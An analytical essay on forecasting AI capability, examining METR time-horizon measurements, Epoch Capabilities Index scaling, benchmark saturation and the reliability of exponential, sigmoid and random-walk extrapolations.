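The new tasks in the November update address part of this problem. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, says METR estimates that the new tasks would take people far longer than the original ones. Some are also more open-ended, including a few that require judgment, at which models are still weaker than at coding.

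Longer tasks give the strongest models more chances to fail, which makes the 50% point easier to find. That point should then depend less on the assumed shape of the curve and on mistakes in three-minute tasks. But estimating how long a task would take is much less reliable than timing someone doing it. METR compared its researchers' estimates with the times people actually took and found that 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four. A task listed at 40 hours could easily take 15 hours or 100.

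Timing people on such tasks would be very expensive. Three successful attempts at each of 20 tasks that take 100 hours would require 6,000 hours of skilled work, more than twice the total in the original study, before counting failures. Only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks in that study succeeded, so the total might be nearer 12,000 hours. The new tasks extend the scale, but METR can't calibrate them as carefully as it did the short ones, and it ended the full title of its update by noting that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

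Very long tasks may also differ in kind from shorter ones. Cotra, who works at METR, points out that a team can easily split up a month-long software project but can't usefully split up an hour of debugging. She suspects that many long projects are collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. If so, an AI system that could reliably do two weeks' work might keep making progress on projects of almost any size, with some copies managing others. Cotra thinks this probably won't work fully, because dividing a six-month project that cleanly might itself take two months. One of her colleagues has suggested measuring a task's difficulty by how long a large team, rather than one person, would need.

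### How much errors in the human times matter

METR treats the time each task takes humans as known exactly. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the online forum LessWrong, dropped this assumption. It accounted for the small number of people who attempted each task, for failed attempts, and for tasks that no one completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

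The horizons themselves were less stable. Including the uncertainty in human completion times widened their intervals by 14%. If METR's human times were all too long or all too short, by about as much as one skilled person's time typically differs from another's, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon would become about 5 or 28 hours.

Yet a shift like that barely changes the trend. If every horizon is 2.3 times too long, correcting the error lowers the line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. Models will then reach month-long tasks 1.2 doublings later than forecast, which is about eight months at the older rate and about four at the newer one. The error matters more to someone who wants to know whether today's model can handle a particular 10-hour job.

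METR estimates how long a task takes people using only the attempts that succeeded. It left out failures because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. But someone who gives up after ten hours would have needed longer than that to finish, so leaving out failures can make tasks seem shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler found that including failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

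Random error in the estimates of task length has the opposite effect, inflating the horizons of the strongest models. The tasks estimated to be longest are likely to include several whose length METR has overestimated. METR's simulations suggested that correcting for this would cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR stressed the uncertainty of that result. The two corrections are of similar size and could roughly cancel out.

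An error that grows with task length is more serious, because it changes the slope of the trend. If METR's estimates are double the true length for its longest tasks but correct for short ones, Claude Opus 4.6's true horizon is 6 hours, and the doubling time since GPT-4 is 5.4 months instead of 4.7. Tom Cunningham of METR raised this possibility before the January update, noting that METR had so few human completion times for long tasks that it could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

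Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real repairs to open-source software. They found a doubling time of about 70 days, about half the 143 days they found for 2024 models on their own tasks. SWE-bench uses estimates of how long a repair would take an engineer who knows the code. Kwa and colleagues suspected that these estimates understate the time an outsider would need, especially for easy repairs. That would make early models' horizons too short and growth look too fast.

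ErnestScribbler's reanalysis does not test one bias of this kind. METR may have given its hardest tasks to its best people, who would finish them sooner than a typical professional. The hard tasks would then look shorter than they are, and models would have improved faster than METR's chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

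## Do equal steps on a chart mean equal gains in ability?

METR's formula treats going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks as the same size step as going from ten-hour tasks to twenty-hour tasks. On a chart with a linear scale, the second step is ten times as tall. Even if METR had timed every task perfectly, its chart wouldn't show whether a model improves as much in both cases.

Hinton's "take the difference" assumes an interval scale, on which one unit means the same amount everywhere. Celsius is an interval scale because warming from 10 to 20 degrees is as much warming as from 20 to 30. Places in a race don't form one, because the winner may finish a second ahead of the runner-up, who may finish a minute ahead of third place. Projecting the same multiple forward also requires the scale to have a true zero. Two metres is twice as long as one, but 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C, because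 0°C is only the freezing point of water.

A percentage score passes both tests as a count of correct answers. A model that answers 40 questions out of 100 correctly has answered twice as many as one that answers 20, and zero means none. But a forecaster cares about the ability behind the answers, and twice as many correct answers may not mean twice the ability.

### One improvement on three maths tests

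Epoch AI has published scores on three maths benchmarks of very different difficulty. GSM8K has word problems for schoolchildren, OTIS Mock AIME has practice problems for a competition aimed at strong American high school students, and FrontierMath has problems that are hard even for professional mathematicians.

| Model | Release | ECI | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath (tiers 1 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
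| LLaMA-13B | February 2023 | 101 | 21% | – | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 92% | 1% | – |
| GPT-4o | November 2024 version | 129 | – | 6% | 0% |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 137 | – | 47% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | – | 91% | 27% |

The measured gap between two models depends on the test. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the score on the competition problems rose by 90 points. On GSM8K it could have risen by at most 8, because GPT-4 was already close to the maximum score. On FrontierMath it would have risen by about 27, since even GPT-4o, a later model than GPT-4, scored zero.

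A benchmark's floor also hides progress. LLaMA-13B would surely have scored zero on FrontierMath, as GPT-4o did, even though GPT-4o is far better at easier problems.

Between the floor and the ceiling, questions differ in difficulty, and many are similar to each other. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI benchmarking has a y-axis problem*, uses FrontierMath's 300 original problems as an example. If 60 of them depend on one skill, a model that acquires it gains 20 percentage points at once. Nobody can distinguish that jump from a broad improvement in mathematics without reading the problems. The ranking of models can also be doubtful, because some solve fewer of the easier problems than another model but more of the hardest.

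### FrontierMath from 2% to 98%

When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024, the best models solved about 2% of its problems. OpenAI's o1 reached 9% that December, and GPT-5 reached 27% the following August. By then Epoch AI had added a harder set of problems, tier 4.

Tier 4 did not stay difficult for long either. In early 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on it, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In June Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on a revised version and 87% on tiers 1 to 3, so the problems that people had graded as harder were no harder for the model. Later in the year OpenAI reported a tier 4 score of 98% in its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement and declared the benchmark saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguished the best models from each other.

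A chart of only the tier 4 percentages would show a gain of nearly 80 points in about half a year, followed by a gain of 10. Because only 12 points were left to gain, progress would appear to slow sharply. Epoch AI has since added a collection of problems that mathematicians had not solved, and scores on it start near zero again.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around saturation by joining benchmarks together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describe the method. It rests on one formula:

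score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

*C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is the benchmark's steepness. The function σ is a sigmoid, the same S-shaped curve that METR fits to its results. It turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

On a benchmark with a steepness of 1, a model one unit below the benchmark's difficulty scores 27%, a model at that difficulty scores 50%, and a model two units above it scores 88%. So going from 27% to 50% is a gain of one unit, and going from 50% to 88% is a gain of two. Each percentage point represents a larger gain in ability near the ceiling. Going from 88% to 98%, as from Claude Fable 5 to GPT-6 Astra on tier 4, is a gain of 1.9 units, while going from 50% to 60% is a gain of only 0.4.

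On a benchmark with a steepness of 2, the same models' scores rise more sharply with ability. A model one unit below the benchmark's difficulty scores 12%, and a model one unit above it scores 88%. Such a benchmark separates models of similar ability well but saturates quickly.

*C*, *D* and *α* aren't known in advance, so Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and had a computer search for the values that best reproduce all the scores. Models tested on more than one benchmark link the benchmarks to one another. In the table above, GPT-4 connects GSM8K to the competition problems, and o1-mini and GPT-5 connect those to FrontierMath. This puts LLaMA-13B and GPT-5 on the same scale although they have no benchmark in common. The researchers left out models with three or fewer scores because they were too weakly connected.

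Scores determine only the differences between abilities and difficulties, so researchers have to choose a zero and a unit for the scale. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has an ability of 2.65. The public index stretches the same kind of scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

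Summarising a model's abilities in one number loses some information. GPT-6 Astra leads the index with 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164. But Fable 5.1 leads 167 to 164 on software engineering benchmarks alone, as Lee shows in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra scores 170 on maths.

### The projection for October 2028

Ho and colleagues found that ability had risen by about 0.55 units a year since 2023 among models that set a record when they came out, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. A year's gain is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, or roughly 13 points on the public index. The fitting procedure uses neither release dates nor training compute, so it does not build in the straight-line trend. The trend also holds up when benchmarks are removed at random, with a median rate of 0.54 over 100 trials. Adding the sparse data from before 2023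 lowered the rate to 0.42.

Extending the line by three years gives an ability of about 4.4 in October 2028, which is like repeating the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 three times. To make that number mean something, Ho and colleagues compared abilities with METR's time horizons and found a close fit (*R*² = 0.85) with this conversion:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69*C* − 4.58)

For GPT-5 it gives about three hours. For October 2028 the paper projects 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

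Those appear to be 168-hour weeks, since the formula gives 17 weeks only on that assumption. In 40-hour working weeks, the projection is about 71 weeks, with an interval of 11 to 126. A model with a 71-week horizon would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person well over a year.

The interval is narrower than it should be. Adding three years of progress at 0.45 or 0.67 units a year to GPT-5's ability and converting the results gives almost exactly the same interval, so it seems to cover only the uncertainty in the slope. It leaves out errors in the conversion, which is extended to horizons nearly a thousand times as long as GPT-5's. Even a tenth of a unit, about two months of progress, changes the horizon by 45%. The published formula gives 11 round-the-clock weeks for an ability of 4.4 and 17 for 4.5.

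### A straight line and an exponential from the same progress

The conversion formula also explains why two well-known charts of AI progress look so different. The frontier rises in nearly a straight line on the index, while METR's horizons rise ever more steeply on a linear axis. Gregory Lewis, a contractor with the research group Forethought, argues in *General capability* (Effective Altruism Forum, 4 August 2026) that the two charts are essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis, and that neither measures ability itself.

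His evidence for the first half is strong. When Epoch AI launched the index, it found that a gain of five points roughly matched one doubling of the time horizon. Lewis found a similar pattern in METR's own data, where every additional 6% of tasks passed goes with about one doubling. So a steady rise in the share of tasks passed appears as exponential growth when measured in hours. This could partly reflect how people work, because the time a person needs may grow exponentially as tasks get harder for them. A child might need a few minutes for a multiplication that an adult does in a second, but few people would conclude that the adult is hundreds of times better at maths.

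The choice of axis changes the answer to simple questions, such as whether GPT-5 was a bigger step than GPT-4. Ho and colleagues estimate abilities of 1.01 for GPT-3, 1.62 for GPT-4 and 2.61 for GPT-5, though they warn that the early data are thin. The table below combines these estimates with the multiples of 36 and 25 that Epoch AI found for time horizons.

| Scale | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to GPT-5 | Second step compared with first |
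|---|---|---|---|
| Ability in the Rosetta Stone paper | 0.61 units | 0.99 units | 1.6 times as large |
| Doublings of the time horizon | 5.2 | 4.6 | 0.9 times as large |
| Time horizon, with GPT-3's as the unit | 35 | 864 | 25 times as large |

Lewis objects most strongly to the scale in the last row. Claude Opus 4.6 had more than double the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which was only three months older. If minutes measured ability, that update would have been a greater advance than everything in the history of computing up to Opus 4.5. *AI benchmarking has a y-axis problem* had treated time horizons as an exception because minutes exist outside the test, but a natural unit of time isn't necessarily a natural unit of ability.

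He doesn't claim that the logarithm is the true scale either. Perhaps time itself is the true scale, and our intuitions compress it as our ears compress loudness. A doubled time horizon could be worth about twice as much to someone who pays for labour by the hour.

The index has a similar weakness. Epoch AI calls it linear, meaning that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally "impressive" from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. But those intervals depend on the choice of a sigmoid, and other curves also fit the scores. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line cut off at 0 and 100%, which explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, against 86.4% for the sigmoid. With the straight line, the step from 50% to 88% is 1.65 times as large as the step from 27% to 50%, rather than twice as large, as it is with the sigmoid. Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem, because even replacing every score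 with the model's rank hardly changes the broad picture.

### Tests designed around current models

He is more worried about how the benchmarks are made. Their designers want to tell current models apart, so they write questions that the best models get right only some of the time. Once a test saturates, they write another. Because the tests change along with the models, a bend in the trend could come from either.

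The possible bend came in 2024, when growth on the index nearly doubled. Epoch AI connects it with the arrival of reasoning models and points out that METR's time horizons also began growing faster that year. Lewis suggests that both changes could instead come from the tests. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards are on average about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, and many test maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are good at. METR's suite changes in a similar way, from programming steps that take a few seconds to whole tasks. If the harder tests in both collections separate models more sharply, a constant rate of improvement could look like an acceleration in both.

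WeirdML was the exception among the four measures that Epoch AI examined. It is a single benchmark of unusual machine learning problems and doesn't switch from one kind of test to another. That fits Lewis's explanation, though he calls his evidence far from conclusive and doesn't estimate how much of the speed-up his explanation would account for. Another reason for caution is that Ho and colleagues' method for detecting accelerations reported one 38% of the time, on average, in simulated data that contained none.

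They also checked whether companies were inflating the index by training for well-known benchmarks. Models scored 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that leading companies report than on those they don't. That gap equals about two and a half months of progress and could be due to chance. This is some evidence against inflation by companies, but the way designers choose questions could still have affected both groups of benchmarks.

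### From 3 minutes to 30, and from 30 minutes to 5 hours

Lewis's argument relies partly on intuitions about what counts as much better. In an October 2026 study, Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, instead used METR's data to examine whether equal multiples are equally hard to achieve. METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption. They used the results of 26 models to estimate how difficult each of METR's 228 tasks is for AI, and fitted a flexible curve relating that difficulty to the human time.

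For most task lengths, the relation between length and difficulty for AI is close to METR's straight line. Between 2 and 30 minutes it is nearly flat, meaning half-hour tasks are hardly more difficult than tasks of a few minutes. A model that can do half of the 3-minute tasks is already close to doing half of the 30-minute ones, so a small improvement multiplies its horizon by ten. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is also a tenfold increase, but it takes a much larger improvement.

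The flexible curve predicted results on held-out tasks better than the straight line on all 12 measures the statisticians used. Most of the improvement in prediction came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the two methods give nearly the same results. The study therefore casts doubt on some of the jumps in horizon in 2023 and 2024, but much less on the recent values.

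Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into time, and found that after rescaling it matched the logarithm of METR's published horizons almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.996). The flat stretch affects so few tasks that METR's straight line averages over it. METR's chart may therefore track ability on METR's tasks better than it tracks the length of task a model can do.

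Projections run into trouble beyond 30 hours, because METR had no tasks longer than that when the statisticians did their work. They see no reason why the relation between task length and difficulty must stay straight there. If month-long tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than week-long ones, a small improvement in models will make horizons much longer. If they are far more difficult, horizons will stall even as models keep getting better. The 71-week projection for 2028 assumes neither happens.

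### The dispute over sudden abilities

An earlier argument about AI progress also concerned the choice of scale. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, listed dozens of tasks on which language models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size, then improved abruptly. If abilities arrived this way, researchers could not predict them from past scores. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford replied that most of these jumps resulted from how the tasks were scored.

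Suppose a model has to write a ten-digit answer and gets credit only if every digit is right. If each digit independently has a 50% chance of being right, the model succeeds about once in a thousand tries. At 80% per digit it succeeds 11% of the time, at 90% it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time. A chart of whole-answer scores would show almost nothing and then a surge, even if accuracy per digit improved steadily.

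Schaeffer's group showed that smoother measures can reveal progress long before a model passes a test. But someone who needs a sum needs the whole answer to be correct, so the sudden improvement is real for them.

### Forecasting a date instead of an amount

Most people who use these charts want to know when AI will be able to do something specific, and for that, equal steps on the chart don't have to mean equal gains in ability. Suppose models can do a certain job once they score 170 on the index, and the best models will reach 170 in a certain month. Relabelling the axis changes the shape of the curve but not the month. The forecaster needs a scale on which past progress has been regular, and a stable relation between scores on that scale and the ability to do the job.

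This answers much of Lewis's objection. A straight line on the index is nearly a straight line on the logarithm of the time horizon, and both give similar dates, so it doesn't matter which measure is closer to true ability. A straight line through the horizons in minutes would give much later dates, but past horizons have not followed such a line. *AI benchmarking has a y-axis problem* similarly recommends following specific milestones and comparing what models produce.

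FrontierMath scores offer a rough test of forecasting with the index's sigmoid. In August 2025 a forecaster could have drawn the curve through two models, o1 (141 on the index, 9% on tiers 1 to 3) and GPT-5 (150, 27%), and assumed that the index would rise 13 points a year. That gives a forecast of about 65% for June 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% that month, a level the curve does not reach until early 2027, about eight months later. The comparison is imperfect because Epoch AI revised at least part of the benchmark in between. The sigmoid still came closer than a straight line through the same two models, which gives just under 50%.

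That trial was fairly easy, because GPT-5 already solved a quarter of the problems. Before any model does well on a test, nearly all the scores lie on the flat bottom of the sigmoid, so very different curves fit them equally well. Ho and colleagues suspect that this makes their method overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks.

The relation between a model's index and its benchmark scores can also change. Llama 2 13B, from 2023, and Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, from 2024, both score about 105 on the index. But according to Epoch AI, the Llama model got 34% on GSM8K and the Qwen model got 66%, perhaps because developers had begun to train small models more heavily on maths and code. A forecaster who had learned the relation from 2023 models would have expected a score of 66% to require a much higher index.

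For the jobs that people worry about most, it may not yet be possible to learn how index scores relate to the ability to do the work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two that score highest on Epoch AI's index, met the standard the organisation sets for an employee. The index score needed to meet that standard could be 175 or 250, and with no model above it yet, researchers can't use the index to estimate when one will get there.

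## How far ahead can a fitted curve be trusted?

A forecaster extending the trend in METR's chart has to choose which past months to fit and what type of curve to use. These choices matter little for a forecast of a few months, but over five years they can change the projected task length from two years of human work to several centuries.

### Five more years from a 12-hour horizon

Claude Opus 4.6's horizon in February 2026 was about 12 hours. If the horizon doubled every seven months, it would double about 8.6 times (60/7) in five years and grow roughly 380-fold, to some 4,600 hours, or a little over two working years of 2,000 hours each. If it doubled every 3.6 months, the rate METR found in November, it would double 16.7 times in five years and grow about 100,000-fold, to some 600 working years.

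Both rates come from METR's data, but from different months. The AI safety researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gave three doubling times for the same chart on the same day. The table applies them, and the November rate, to a 12-hour horizon:

| Period | Doubling time | Multiple over five years | Resulting horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend | 210 days | 410 | 2.5 working years |
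| 2024 | 185 days | 940 | 5.6 working years |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 12,000 | 71 working years |
| Update of November 2026 | 3.6 months | 100,000 | 620 working years |

Even rounding the doubling time changes the projection. When METR (2026) released its January task suite, it calculated a long-run doubling time of 196 days and called this seven months. The figure is closer to six and a half months, and using the exact value raises the five-year projection from 2.3 working years to 3.8.

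Uncertainty about today's horizon matters less than uncertainty about the doubling time. The top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is about 12 times the bottom, while the five-year projection with a 3.6-month doubling time is about 270 times the one with a seven-month doubling time. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but varying 3.6 months by 10% in either direction gives five-year multiples from 36,000 to 375,000. A task of 600 working years would take 120 people five years, so nobody could time a person doing it.

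Fitting a curve to a long stretch of data makes a forecaster less likely to mistake a lucky run for a trend, but a short, recent stretch is better if the pace has really changed. Epoch AI found acceleration on three of four measures, which favours the short stretch, but those three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers. The fourth measure is weak evidence against acceleration because it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

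So far, the faster doubling time seen in recent months has given the better forecast. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025. Twenty-one months later, that horizon would be 8 hours with a seven-month doubling time and 38 hours with a four-month one. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a report by The Information that, by November 2026, models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. But this is one successful forecast over less than two years, and a five-year projection depends on the same pace lasting almost three times as long.

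### Four curves from the same starting point

Let *h* be the time horizon *t* months from now and *h*₀ the horizon today. Four types of curve come up in arguments about AI progress:

- Linear: *h* = *h*₀ + *at*, where *a* is the gain in hours per month.
- Exponential: *h* = *h*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*), where *d* is the doubling time in months.
- Superexponential: *h* = *h*₀ / (1 − *t*/*T*)^*k*. Each doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the one before, and the horizon becomes infinite after *T* months.
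- Sigmoid: *h* = *H* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀))). The horizon levels off at a ceiling, *H*. At the inflection point, *t*₀, it is at half the ceiling and gains hours fastest.

In the table below, every curve starts at 12 hours and takes six months to reach 24 hours. On the superexponential curve, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The sigmoid has a ceiling of 200 hours.

| Curve | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 5 years |
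|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 36 hours | 60 | 84 | 132 |
| Exponential | 48 hours | 192 | 768 | 12,288 |
| Superexponential | 52 hours | 346 | 4,979 | infinite |
| Sigmoid | 45 hours | 114 | 172 | 198 |

After a year, the last three curves differ by only seven hours, and METR's measurements are far too uncertain to tell them apart. After three years, the highest of them is nearly 30 times the lowest.

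The straight line is the easiest curve to rule out. METR compared curves on models released from early 2019 to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than either a line or a hyperbola, the superexponential curve with *k* = 1, on which every doubling takes half as long as the last. A gentler superexponential, like the one in the table, is much harder to exclude. After METR added the January tasks, its long-run trend was slightly less straight on a logarithmic chart.

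The main argument for a superexponential curve is that AI now speeds up AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if this acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". The extrapolation is naive, as she says, because a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date must fail before that date, and the formula can't be used to predict when. Whether the acceleration compounds depends on how research works, which a chart of past horizons doesn't show.

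### Why the ceiling stays hidden

Long before the inflection point, the exponential term in the sigmoid's formula is much larger than 1, so the 1 hardly matters. Without it, the formula becomes

*h* ≈ *H*e^(−*rt*₀) × e^(*rt*)

Well before its inflection point, a logistic curve is practically an ordinary exponential. The ceiling *H* and the inflection date *t*₀ appear only in the combination *H*e^(−*rt*₀), where *r* is the growth rate, so early data can determine that combination but not *H* or *t*₀ separately. If a forecaster doubles the ceiling and moves the inflection point one doubling time later, the early part of the curve stays practically the same.

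When the horizon has reached 1% of its ceiling, the sigmoid is 1% below the exponential it started on, and at 10% of the ceiling it is 10% below. The doubling time is then only 11% longer than at the start. That difference is smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023, which is about 20% either side. At a quarter of the ceiling the doubling time is a third longer, which might be noticeable, but by then the ceiling is only two doublings away.

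A trend that has not slowed is good evidence that any ceiling is at least a few times higher than the present level, but it can't show whether that ceiling is ten times higher or a million times higher.

METR gives two reasons for not fitting a sigmoid to its horizons. The better one is that when only the left side of the curve is available, small differences in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings. METR also says a sigmoid fits poorly because it has seen no sign of growth slowing, but this is too strong, since a sigmoid with a distant ceiling fits such data as well as an exponential does.

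### A plateau forecast from February 2026

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data supported a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. METR had reported in 2025 that fitting a sigmoid gave an inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to 15 record-setting models, ending with GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and got an inflection point of 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper.

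A fitted curve's projection depends heavily on how the fit measures errors. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts equally for GPT-2 and GPT-5. Ge and colleagues fitted the horizon itself, so overestimating GPT-2's two-second horizon by a factor of two counts as an error of two seconds, while the same overestimate for GPT-5 counts as an error of more than two hours. The early models therefore had almost no influence, and the five models released in 2025 mostly determined the curve's three parameters.

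Ge and colleagues' sigmoid had a typical (root-mean-square) error of about 5 minutes against the measured horizons, compared with about 18 for METR's exponential. But METR did not choose its curve to minimise errors in minutes, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. They also tested their curves only on the data used to fit them.

Their main model splits a system's ability into two parts:

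horizon = *γ*₁ × base × (1 + *γ*₂ × reasoning)

"Base" is what a language model can do without special training in reasoning, and "reasoning" is what that training adds. Each follows its own sigmoid over time, and *γ*₁ and *γ*₂ set how much each contributes. Because the parts multiply, a new technology can keep the total growing after an older one levels off. Ge and colleagues estimated that base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. The horizon would then level off unless there were another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

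They support this with a proof about a simplified case, in which several sigmoids, one for each technology, have evenly spaced inflection points and are multiplied together. The product grows exponentially at first, but its growth rate falls each time a technology passes its inflection point, and it levels off after the last one. With four technologies, the rate drops to roughly three quarters of its original value, then a half, then a quarter. The proof therefore describes a slowing trend, whereas METR's trend had been getting faster. Only the fitted model, in which reasoning switches on partway through, can produce a speed-up.

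### What METR measured afterwards

The simple sigmoid failed almost at once. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, here June 2025, when the best measured horizon was below the 2 hours 17 minutes that GPT-5 reached in August. The curve's ceiling was therefore at most about four and a half hours. METR had posted a result for Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon is about five hours, in December 2025, before the paper came out, and it added Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, eleven days after the paper's date.

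The two-part model lasted longer because its forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026. With a seven-month doubling time, the horizon would have grown from GPT-5's level to just under 7 hours by then and about 11 hours by late November. GPT-5's horizon is 55% longer on METR's January suite than on the suite Ge and colleagues used, so those values become about 10 and 16 hours on the newer scale. The horizon Faisal reports, a working week, is about 40 hours. That figure rests on estimated task times, but even half of it would exceed both values, so the horizon outgrew METR's long-run exponential as well as the plateau.

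Ge and colleagues had called both the plateau and continued exponential growth plausible. They could argue that 2026 brought the further breakthrough their model required. But they hadn't specified in advance what would count as a breakthrough, and if any burst of progress qualifies, no measurement could contradict the model. Someone could fit the same sigmoid to the November data and get a later inflection point and a higher ceiling, but that estimate would be no more reliable than the old one as long as growth shows no sign of slowing.

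### Hinton's recipe as a random walk

METR's exponential trend isn't based on a theory. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, so the exponential is a pattern in the results and not an assumption of the method. It might last for decades or stop next year. One way to judge is to look at how long similar patterns lasted in other technologies.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this with the costs of products from transistors to beer. They assumed that the logarithm of a technology's cost follows a random walk with drift:

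*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + *μ* + *n*(*t*)

Here *y* is the logarithm of the cost, *μ* is the drift (the average change per year), and *n* is a random surprise with standard deviation *σ*. The same equation works for a quantity that rises, such as a time horizon.

To estimate the drift from *m* years of data, the natural method is to average the yearly changes. When they are added up, every value in the middle cancels out, because each is the end of one change and the start of the next. What remains is

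estimated drift = (last value − first value) / *m*

This is Hinton's recipe applied to logarithms. The estimated drift depends only on the first and last years, but the years in between show how much the yearly changes vary around it.

A forecast for *τ* years ahead can go wrong in two ways. New surprises accumulate, adding *σ*² to the variance of the error each year, or *τσ*² in all. The estimated drift is also slightly wrong, with a variance of *σ*²/*m*, and carrying it forward *τ* years multiplies that variance by *τ*². Together:

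error variance = *σ*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

With five years of data, this gives:

| Years ahead | Error variance | Share from not knowing the drift | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2*σ*² | 17% | 1.1*σ* |
| 2 | 2.8*σ*² | 29% | 1.7*σ* |
| 5 | 10*σ*² | 50% | 3.2*σ* |
| 10 | 30*σ*² | 67% | 5.5*σ* |

When Hinton compares today with five years ago and looks five years ahead, half of the error variance comes from not knowing the true rate of progress and half from surprises that haven't happened yet. More data reduces only the first half. Twenty years of data would cut the total from 10*σ*² to 6.25*σ*², provided the rate had stayed the same throughout.

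An error in the latest measurement also affects the forecast twice. Suppose today's horizon is measured at 12 hours but is really 6. The starting point and the estimated growth over five years are then both double what they should be, so the five-year forecast is four times too high.

METR's regression assumes that models scatter around a fixed line, so a model well above the line is little help in predicting the next one. A random walk instead assumes that progress continues from its current level, so each surprise permanently shifts the forecast. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate cost forecasts than regression on average, especially over short periods. If AI progress behaves the same way, error bands around a regression line are too narrow.

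### The test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the theory on historical data. They took six years of prices for a technology, which give five yearly changes, then forecast prices for the following years and compared the forecasts with the actual prices. They repeated this for every possible starting year, which gave 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead.

The errors grew with time as the formula predicts, but the mean squared error was about twice the predicted size, so typical errors were around 40% larger. Surprises tended to persist, with one good year often followed by another, and when Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the theory matched the data well. The match is less impressive than it looks because they chose the strength of this effect to make the error sizes agree, though a single value did fit forecasts from 1 to 20 years ahead. Over the longest periods, progress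 was slightly slower than forecast.

In their data, the cost of transistors fell by 0.50 in natural logarithms a year, or about 39%, with a *σ* of 0.24. Applying the basic formula to five years of data would give a forecast of a twelvefold fall in cost over the next five years, with a typical range from sixfold to 26-fold.

Technologies that improve faster also improve less regularly. Across the 53 technologies, *σ* was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. A seven-month doubling time is a rate of 1.19 a year, faster than anything in the data (DNA sequencing is closest, at 0.84). If the relation still holds at that speed, *σ* is about 0.9, and a typical five-year error is a factor of 18. The projection of 2.3 working years then has a typical range of about six weeks to about 42 years. The 3.6-month trend's projection of 600 years is just under two standard deviations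 above the 2.3-year projection, so by the standards of other technologies, a forecaster who believed in the seven-month trend should not have ruled it out.

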